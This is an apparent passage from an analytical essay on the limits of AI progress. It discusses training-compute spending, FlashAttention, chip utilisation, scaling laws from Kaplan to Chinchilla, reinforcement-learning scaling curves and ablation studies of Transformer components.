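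These numbers are rough. Epoch AI took OpenAI's spending from press reports and subtracted its own estimate of what the final runs cost. It didn't count even large trial runs as final runs. Epoch AI also warns in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that the reports were projections with unclear categories: $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization". These add up to $4 billion, not $5 billion. With the smaller total, the final runs' share would still be only about an eighth, so the uncertainty doesn't change the main finding.

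No equally detailed breakdown exists for a later year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but the $50 billion includes the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI adds that other AI companies also use more of their research compute for experiments than for final training runs.

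The price of one training run therefore greatly understates the effort of building a model, and comparing that price with the model's capability leaves out most of the spending. If Cottier's cost shares applied to OpenAI's spending, each dollar spent on a final run would come with nine more dollars of compute and four to ten dollars of staff costs, so the final run would be 5–7% of the total. The two sources cover different projects, and some of OpenAI's research was for later models, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

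The final run is a much larger share of the project when a team follows a known design. Zhang and colleagues, in a note on carbon emissions, estimate that ablations, smaller comparison models and downtime roughly doubled OPT-175B's total emissions. The final run was therefore about half of the project, compared with a tenth at OpenAI. The OPT team had taken most of its hyperparameters from GPT-3 and was trying to match that model, so it had much less to discover. Epoch AI concludes that if most of the money goes into exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can get the same results for a fraction of the original cost.

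High spending on experiments only partly supports the ceiling argument. It shows that builders don't know in advance what will work and that trying things at scale is expensive, but it doesn't show that the things they find are getting less valuable. Judging that would require knowing what the experiments yielded, and companies publish very little about it.

### Systems work and chip utilisation

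Some of the labour goes into getting more useful arithmetic out of the same chips. A well-known example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on each chip having both a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one close to the arithmetic units. Attention compares the tokens of a passage with each other, so 4,000 tokens give a grid of 16 million match scores. A straightforward program writes the grid to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights out, and reads them again to average the values, leaving the arithmetic units idle for much of this time.

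FlashAttention gets the same result without ever storing the whole grid. For one query with match scores s₁, s₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, attention has to calculate:

output = (e^s₁ × v₁ + e^s₂ × v₂ + …) ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

The numerator and denominator are both sums, so the chip can build them up in pieces. It loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, calculates the scores for that block, adds their contributions to two running totals and discards the scores. After the last block, it divides one total by the other and writes out the answer. The exponentials could become too large for the chip to represent, so the program subtracts the highest score so far from each score and rescales both totals whenever it finds a higher one. In the backward pass, the chip recalculates the scores instead of fetching them from memory. This takes a little more arithmetic but moves so much less data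 to and from memory that the work finishes sooner.

The first version of FlashAttention made attention up to about three times as fast. The gain for a whole training run is smaller, because attention is only part of the work. If attention takes 30% of each step, making it three times as fast shortens the step by 20%. FlashAttention lets a team process more tokens in a month or train on longer passages, but like other systems work, it doesn't change what a model learns from each token.

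Engineers have to do other systems work because the chips exchange results at every step. A cluster that calculates for 8 seconds and then communicates for 2 does useful arithmetic 80% of the time. With four times as many chips and the same batch of text, the calculation takes 2 seconds. If the exchange still takes 2 seconds, the useful share falls to 50%. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by dividing the model differently between chips, or by sending one set of results while the chips calculate the next, but they need new solutions as clusters grow.

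How much utilisation has improved is a matter of dispute. An early version of Byrnes's essay on algorithmic progress allowed for a gain of up to 20 times from this kind of optimisation. A reader, who had drafted the reply with the help of an AI model, objected that utilisation in published runs had varied by less than a factor of two in six years:

| Run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
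| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

The figures for Olmo 3 (41%) and SmolLM3 (about 30%) are in the same range. Byrnes accepted the objection and rewrote the passage, but he kept the factor of 20 for comparing a careless first program with a well-optimised one on the same hardware. The objection and the factor of 20 can both be right, because the reader was comparing runs from different years that all had good engineers, while Byrnes was asking how badly a run would go without them.

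Utilisation is also hard to compare across generations of chips. Newer chips have higher peaks, and engineers have to rewrite programs to take advantage of them, so utilisation can stay constant while useful arithmetic per chip increases greatly. Builders can raise the peak by using less precise numbers, which is why the figure for Llama 4 is converted to a 16-bit equivalent. Utilisation normally describes a run only while it is working, so it wouldn't include the weeks OPT-175B lost.

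The figures fit Byrnes's account of engineers working hard just to keep utilisation level. Reaching the same utilisation takes more work on 32,000 chips than on one, and that work lets engineers use the larger cluster.

### The compute needed to find an improvement

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether legal limits on computing power would slow algorithmic progress. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were built on. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original publication, including ablations. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where he could.

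The amount of compute varies widely between projects. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. In 2024, experiments on multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times as much. A typical SmolLM3 trial in 2025, with 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 45 times as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

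Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute. Most of these were new ways of spreading the same calculation over many chips, so a few training steps were enough to show that they worked. They could still need a lot of hardware; one method for dividing a model among chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Among the innovations that did need training runs, compute rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware speed by a factor of 2.14. Barnett sums this up as a doubling every year. Computing power per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more money on each innovation as well as getting more compute for their money.

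This seems to support premise 2, but it has two possible explanations. Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, leaving ones that only show their value in large experiments. Or they may have used larger computers because they had them, which would fit Barnett's finding that the compute for an innovation is correlated with the hardware available. His catalogue can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure how much each innovation helped. If the later innovations brought larger gains, the return on compute might not have fallen. Barnett suggests measuring the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation as a next step.

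He then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict limits on compute and hardware. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100 chips. He concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The dates in Barnett's table make this less reassuring. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2 did, and the least compute-intensive took 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP. The half that would have fitted under the cap consists mostly of older innovations, along with methods that hardly needed training. Several of these methods would have broken the limit on hardware, so fewer than half of the 36 would have passed both limits. Barnett expects that if the upward trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that needs training will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps at that level may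 slow progress. But companies trained leading models in 2025 with 10 to 100 times that much compute.

Barnett's catalogue also omits the compute used on failed ideas and on follow-up studies that confirm an idea at larger scale, because it counts only published successes. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that these omissions are large, though his list contains no unpublished work from closed companies. Five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. The published experiments for those five used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well over twice as much as SmolLM3's final run, and DeepSeek's research as a whole must have used more.

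### What less effort would have achieved

Barnett distinguishes the compute that researchers used from the compute they needed, and this distinction applies to all of these records. Teams with fewer chips would probably run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different kinds of improvement. His figures come from a period when leading companies had plenty of compute, so they can't show how well researchers would have adapted to having less.

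The same problem affects labour. OPT-175B's engineers lowered the learning rate, changed the limit on gradient size and updated their software, and the run eventually finished. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully ablate the changes they made during the run without drastically increasing the compute. Some of the changes may have rescued the run and others may have had no effect. The GPT-4.5 team likewise said that some mid-run changes helped more than expected, but it had no second run to compare with. One team member said that things that look very bad turn out to be fine about half the time. A log of every investigation would therefore include many hours of work that turned out to be unnecessary, although the engineers couldn't have known which hours those were at the time.

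Some of the work essential to building a model goes unrecorded. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Andrej Karpathy discusses AlexNet, the network that made a sudden advance in image recognition in 2012. He thinks its architecture and training algorithm would have looked very familiar to a researcher from 1989. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who had since built faster chips, larger hard drives, and the online services that people used to collect and label the pictures. He calls such work the "dark matter" of progress. A time sheet for AlexNet would omit nearly all of this work and show only the final assembly.

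Of these records, OPT-175B comes closest to testing whether a team can get similar results with less work. A small team copied most of GPT-3's settings and matched its average results approximately on tasks without worked examples, but the model did worse than GPT-3 when the prompt included some. The team also had newer chips and more than a year of other people's published work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labour. To measure the effect of a single decision made during training, Meta would have had to train the model again without it, on the same 992 chips for up to another two months.

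## Scaling-law experiments

Developers can rarely afford to train a large model twice to measure the effect of one decision, but they can train hundreds of small models. In a scaling-law experiment, they train small models of many sizes, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a larger model will perform. This is the most direct test of premise 3, the claim that shrinking gains add up to a limited total. If existing methods are near a hard limit, the largest models should perform worse than a curve fitted to the smaller ones would predict.

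### How researchers measure a scaling law

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They measured the models' loss on text held back from training at twelve levels of training compute, each double the last, up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each level they estimated the lowest loss any model size could reach, and fitted a curve to those twelve estimates. Then they trained one model with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about three times their previous maximum. Its loss was 2.943, in line with the curve.

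Such curves are usually power laws, in which every tenfold increase in one quantity shrinks another by the same percentage. A power law is a straight line on a graph whose axes are both logarithmic, so departures from it are easy to see.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, made the first broad survey of scaling. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team split each training set into subsets whose sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude and searched for the best model for each, using roughly 50 years of chip time. Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four fields, but at very different rates. Ten times as many images roughly halved the error rate of an image classifier, while ten times as much text cut the loss of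 a word-level language model by only 14%.

Hestness and colleagues mostly measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, while existing theory had predicted much faster improvement, with exponents of 0.5 or 1. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the error curve without making it steeper. The team expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some labels are wrong and some outcomes are unpredictable. They produced such a floor in toy problems, but none of their four real applications reached one.

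### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

OpenAI extended the method to Transformers and to training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by 11%. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

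Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times as large and train it on only about twice as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, other developers built still larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens too.

DeepMind then tested the advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated the best model size in three ways. The simplest used nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, DeepMind trained models of different sizes and gave each one just enough text to use up the compute. The best size was the one with the lowest loss. It fell between the extremes, because a very large model saw too little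 text and a very small one couldn't make full use of what it saw.

The best model size and the best amount of training text each grew roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. By this rule, Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, was at least four times too large for the compute used to train it.

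To check, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using the same compute budget as Gopher. That budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in the valley experiment. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so the new balance of size and text may not explain the whole improvement. Two comparable large runs were also too few to establish that 70 billion parameters was exactly the right size.

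### The formula and the cost of halving the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula that separates the effects of model size and data:

loss = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is again the floor, also called the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The term A ÷ N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B ÷ D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

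The constants in the original publication were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot, and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because of a badly chosen setting, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. The corrected fit also gives about 20:

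loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075. The predicted loss is 1.974, of which a larger model and more text could in principle remove 0.157.

Halving the reducible loss takes much more than twice the compute. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can make the model 1% larger only by using about 1% less text. That change lowers the size penalty by about a per cent of itself and raises the data penalty by about b per cent of itself. The loss is lowest when the two effects cancel:

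a × (A ÷ N^a) = b × (B ÷ D^b)

The two penalties therefore stay in the same proportion whenever the compute budget is divided well between parameters and tokens, so halving their sum means halving each. Halving the size penalty takes 2^(1/a), or 7.3, times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/b), or 6.7, times as many tokens. Compute must then grow about 49 times, the product of the two factors.

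The same reasoning gives the scaling exponent for compute. Shrinking both penalties by a factor k takes k^(1/a + 1/b) times the compute, so:

reducible loss ∝ 1 ÷ C^(ab ÷ (a + b))

With the corrected constants, ab ÷ (a + b) is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute, and three halvings after Chinchilla would take almost 120,000 times its compute. One halving takes just under three years if compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year, but about 15 years if spending levels off and compute grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year.

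The factor of 49 is uncertain. Moving both exponents up or down by one standard error changes it to about 40 or 61, and the original unrounded constants give 88. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to their own smaller runs and got an exponent of about 0.1, which would make the factor about 1,000. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the floor, because a lower floor leaves more loss to remove and tends to need a smaller exponent to match the same data. Researchers are still proposing replacements for the formula, as in *Skaling* (2026).

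### What the curve implies about a ceiling

Within the range of these experiments, scaling never stopped reducing loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend breaking at the upper end, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher after training with far more compute than the runs used to design it. Hoffmann and colleagues did find a slight bend in the curve, but a formula with a floor, E, predicts one because loss falls more slowly in percentage terms as it nears E. But Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and leading models in 2025 used roughly 17 to 170 times as much, so the experiments can't rule out a point somewhere in between where scaling stops helping.

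Scaling-law experiments do support premise 2, and the diminishing returns are steep. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that progress in several fields had relied so heavily on growing computing power that it would soon become economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. They concluded that further progress would need much more efficient methods, either within deep learning or outside it.

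One reply is that a scaling law holds the training recipe fixed, while in practice better recipes keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, as when nanochat matched GPT-2 cheaply. The argument also depends on what people can afford, so even if Thompson and colleagues are right, their limit would move with prices and budgets. An algorithmic breakthrough would move it a long way. For example, doubling the scaling exponent would reduce the increase in compute needed for each halving from 49-fold to 7-fold.

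The floor E limits loss, but not necessarily capability. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated the difference by imagining a string of random tokens added to every text. The loss rises by a constant that no model can remove, but the models' abilities do not change. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance above the floor is therefore a better measure than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in that distance could bring a large improvement in quality.

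The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of only 0.026 between two models that differed by 7.6 percentage points on MMLU. A perfect predictor's loss would be another 0.157 below Chinchilla's. Losses add up over a passage, so for a typical passage of 100 tokens, the perfect predictor would give the correct text about six million times as much probability as Chinchilla does. The formula doesn't predict how many more exam questions a model would answer correctly or how many more working computer programs it would write, and a model could stop improving at a task that matters while its loss keeps falling.

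Estimates of the floor are rough too. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82. That difference is most of the remaining distance between Chinchilla's loss and the corrected floor, so the two fits give very different estimates of how near models are to the limit. The floor also depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated where a ceiling might be after noticing that two of their power laws conflicted. Because they expected the amount of training text to grow so slowly, their law for compute eventually predicted lower losses than their law for data allowed. The two laws crossed at about 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. This suggested that the laws would fail by then, but the researchers also conjectured that Transformer language models might reach their maximum performance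 there, having extracted all the reliable information in text.

The conflict came from their advice on model size. If training text grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the data law allows loss to fall with an exponent of 0.0475, almost as fast as the 0.050 of the compute law. The crossing point then moves too far away to matter in practice, as long as developers can find enough text. The signs of a possible limit of the Transformer came mostly from how the small models had been trained.

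### How engineering changes the law

The results of following the wrong advice could have looked like a ceiling on progress. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2%. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and used almost three times the compute, but scored only 76.6%. Someone comparing the two might have concluded that scaling had stopped working. Chinchilla scored 77.4% with less than half of GPT-3's parameters because it was trained on far more text.

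Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the mistake on the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its models, so short runs ended while the rate was still high. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They approximately reproduced Kaplan's setup, then corrected one thing at a time and measured the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and a higher one means that model size should grow faster.

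| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84–0.86 |
| Counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50–0.52 |

The largest correction was to count the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. Kaplan's team had left this layer out. Because it makes up a larger share of a smaller model, the omission understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest, which distorted the slope.

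The second correction concerned the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. It lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Some small models should have finished training before that, so they needed extra text to get through the warm-up. This made the best amount of text for small compute budgets seem larger than it was.

Matching the decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought was the main cause, made little difference. Porian and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by tuning the batch size, the learning rate and an AdamW setting that controls how long it averages past gradients. Kaplan's fixed batch of about half a million tokens had left the small models with only a few hundred updates. His team had noticed the batch problem and tried to correct for it mathematically, which is why it published an exponent of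 0.73 instead of the 0.88 it first measured.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently traced part of the discrepancy to the last layer. In a small experiment with models of up to 5 million parameters, they found that tuning the learning rate was necessary but lowering it during training was not. They did not identify the warm-up problem. The schedule explanation has persisted since both investigations, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still traces Kaplan's mistake to measurements taken early in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla result holds under sizeable changes to the assumptions behind it.

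These findings matter for the ceiling argument because bad settings do not affect all model sizes equally. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5, but made little difference to the largest. Small models trained with bad settings therefore make the curve look steeper than it is, and if a larger model falls short of that curve, the reason may only be that the small ones were badly trained. Only the setup with tuned settings produced a curve that extrapolated well.

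Hestness and colleagues found that their language models did worse than the power law predicted once the training sets grew large, as they would if they were reaching a ceiling. They attributed this to bad training settings, tried larger batches and higher learning rates, and usually closed much of the gap. The smooth curves in published papers are thus partly the result of researchers noticing that a model has departed from the predicted trend and adjusting its training until it fits. This is a good reason to doubt that an unexpected plateau is a hard limit, though it also lets researchers explain away a real limit.

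Tuning for scaling laws needn't use much compute. Porian and colleagues used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for their tuning sweep and one scaling experiment, around 1/1,600 of Chinchilla's training compute. The resulting law predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget within 15% of the size DeepMind chose. Porian and colleagues calculated afterwards that a much smaller sweep would have found similar settings.

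One of their results is hard to classify as either engineering or a breakthrough. Lowering the learning rate during the run hardly changed the best model size, but it reduced the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. It also seemed to improve the scaling exponent, meaning that the loss fell faster as compute increased. A learning-rate schedule is an ordinary part of a training recipe, but a better exponent is the kind of improvement expected from a breakthrough. The effect may not hold for models larger than the small ones they tested.

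Developers also deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split between parameters and training tokens. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on almost 3,700. By the corrected formula, a model with about 14 billion parameters could have reached SmolLM3's loss with less than an eighth of the training compute. The formula is unreliable this far from the runs it was fitted to, but it's clear that a larger model would have needed less training compute. Hugging Face used the extra compute to get a model small enough to fit on a phone.

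### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly use compute for reinforcement learning, as well as pre-training, to make models more capable. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, it took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute, so developers could scale it up about 27 times before it used as much compute as pre-training.

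Those figures come from the largest published study of how it scales, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems from training and regularly measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, with 16 attempts at each problem. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

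pass rate = R₀ + (P − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate near the start, and P is the plateau that the curve approaches. C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets the curve's steepness. For example, if s is 1, the model makes half of the gain by M, three quarters by 3M and 90% by 9M, so compute beyond 9M can add at most the last 10%.

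The ceiling in this formula applies only to a given model, dataset and training recipe. Khatri and colleagues began with runs of about 4,000 chip-hours that changed one part of the recipe at a time. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then took out one component after another in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of each of these longer runs and checked it against the second half. For their longest run, they used the first 50,000 chip-hours to predict the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. ScaleRL's plateau was a pass rate of about 61%. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of two percentage points.

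Some changes only helped the model reach the plateau sooner. In one common setup, some chips generate a batch of attempts while others sit idle until they can train on it. Having the first group generate continuously, and sending it new parameters as soon as they are ready, reduces this idle time. This change made training much more efficient but left the plateau about where it was. Because Khatri and colleagues measured compute in chip-hours, not FLOP, their efficiency gains include those from this kind of systems work.

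Other changes raised the plateau. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the estimate from 52% to 61% by fixing a numerical fault. The software that writes the attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the training rule is very sensitive to the ratio of those probabilities. A different loss function for reinforcement learning, larger batches and longer reasoning also raised the plateau. Larger batches and longer reasoning did worse than the alternatives at first and overtook them later, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong choice.

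The effect of a change depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from ScaleRL, the plateau hardly moved, even when they removed the numerical fix that had raised it by nine points in the earlier setup. The remaining components had apparently made the 8-billion-parameter model less sensitive to the numerical fault. This poses a difficulty for premise 4, because a team with the earlier recipe would have seen its results level off near 52% and might have concluded that reinforcement learning needed a new idea, when it needed a more precise calculation. However, the study found no way for the 8-billion-parameter model to keep improving indefinitely on these problems.

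The gains also depend on model scale. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token. Scout reached a much higher plateau than the smaller model and passed its results with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The numerical fix helped Scout even within the full recipe, and testing only the smaller model would not have shown this benefit. Two models with different architectures aren't enough to establish a law relating the plateau to model size, which the study leaves for future work. However, the comparison suggests that pre-training can limit a model's plateau in reinforcement learning, and that more pre-training compute can raise that plateau.

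Researchers have since questioned how often the plateau matters in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it usually appears only in a late stage that most training runs lack the compute to reach. Several studies from 2026 therefore use a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. Both laws fitted the measured part of the runs almost perfectly. The simpler one must fail eventually, because scores can't go above 100%, but a good fit to either doesn't show how far away the plateau is.

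Forecasts for reinforcement learning also extend only a short way beyond the compute used to fit them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to twice that compute, and that forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. Khatri and colleagues extended their curves to two to three times the compute used for fitting. A plateau estimated from runs like these could easily be wrong for a developer planning to use ten times as much compute.

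## Controlled tests of architectures and optimizers

Ablations and other controlled tests vary the method, whereas scaling-law experiments mostly keep it fixed and vary the compute. The tests of method are therefore relevant to premise 4, the claim that only an algorithmic breakthrough can raise the ceiling. If past gains came from many small refinements, builders can reasonably expect further gains from refinement. The ceiling argument looks stronger if nearly all the gains came from one or two changes of method.

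### Taking a modern Transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes had made language models more efficient since 2012. They started from a small "modern" Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components for older ones, one at a time. They retuned the learning rate for each version and compared the training compute each one needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

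These are very weak models. A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. Reaching that loss takes only about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Working at this size lets a team with eight ageing chips run the whole programme in a few days.

| Older component | Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
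| Normalisation after attention | Normalisation before attention | 1.87 |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |
| SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

An activation is the simple function a network applies to its internal numbers between one layer's multiplications and the next layer's. Position encodings give attention the order of the tokens, and normalisation rescales the internal numbers to keep them in a workable range. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimizer and uses the same learning rate for every parameter.

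None of these gains is large, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the activation, position encoding, normalisation and schedule together. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. When they included the step from an LSTM to the Transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

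They explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing each old part this way would attribute to the part a loss that comes partly from the mismatch. If they are right, ablations of a finished recipe systematically overstate how much each component contributes, and anyone who multiplies published gains together will overestimate the total. Dozens of separate 1.2-fold improvements would also be less likely to compound, at least where they all concern the inside of the same network.

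### How a better exponent becomes a large gain

An overall gain of 7.9 is far too small to explain the progress of the 2010s. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, on the same web text with the same tokenizer. Then they fitted a power law to the best results for each architecture, using a floor of 1.9 throughout:

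loss − 1.9 = A ÷ C^α

The LSTM had an α of 0.067 and an A of 39.7, the retro Transformer 0.089 and 74.9, and the modern Transformer 0.093 and 86.2. The two Transformers therefore improve with compute at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improves more slowly.

To get the compute-equivalent gain of the retro Transformer over the LSTM, suppose that the Transformer uses compute C and the LSTM needs compute C′ to reach the same loss. The two curves then have the same height:

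39.7 ÷ C′^0.067 = 74.9 ÷ C^0.089

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

gain = C′ ÷ C = (39.7 ÷ 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33

If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the improvement would be scale-invariant. Here the power is about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
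|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.46 | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.30 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.53 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

These numbers are approximate, because the published constants are rounded and the gain is very sensitive to them. The gains are large because loss falls so slowly with compute. At 10²² FLOP, the LSTM's predicted loss is only about 0.5 higher than the Transformer's, but the LSTM would need more than a thousand times as much compute to close that gap.

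Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, roughly 10²² FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and training text, from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's, contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The Transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the factors multiply. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930, which still appears in the abstract on the ICML website and in some commentaries.

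The factor of 2.6 is uncertain because it combines the measured 1.33 for the modern recipe with a factor of 2 for mixture of experts taken from other papers, and because it assumes that the 1.33 stays constant. If the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the modern recipe's advantage would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

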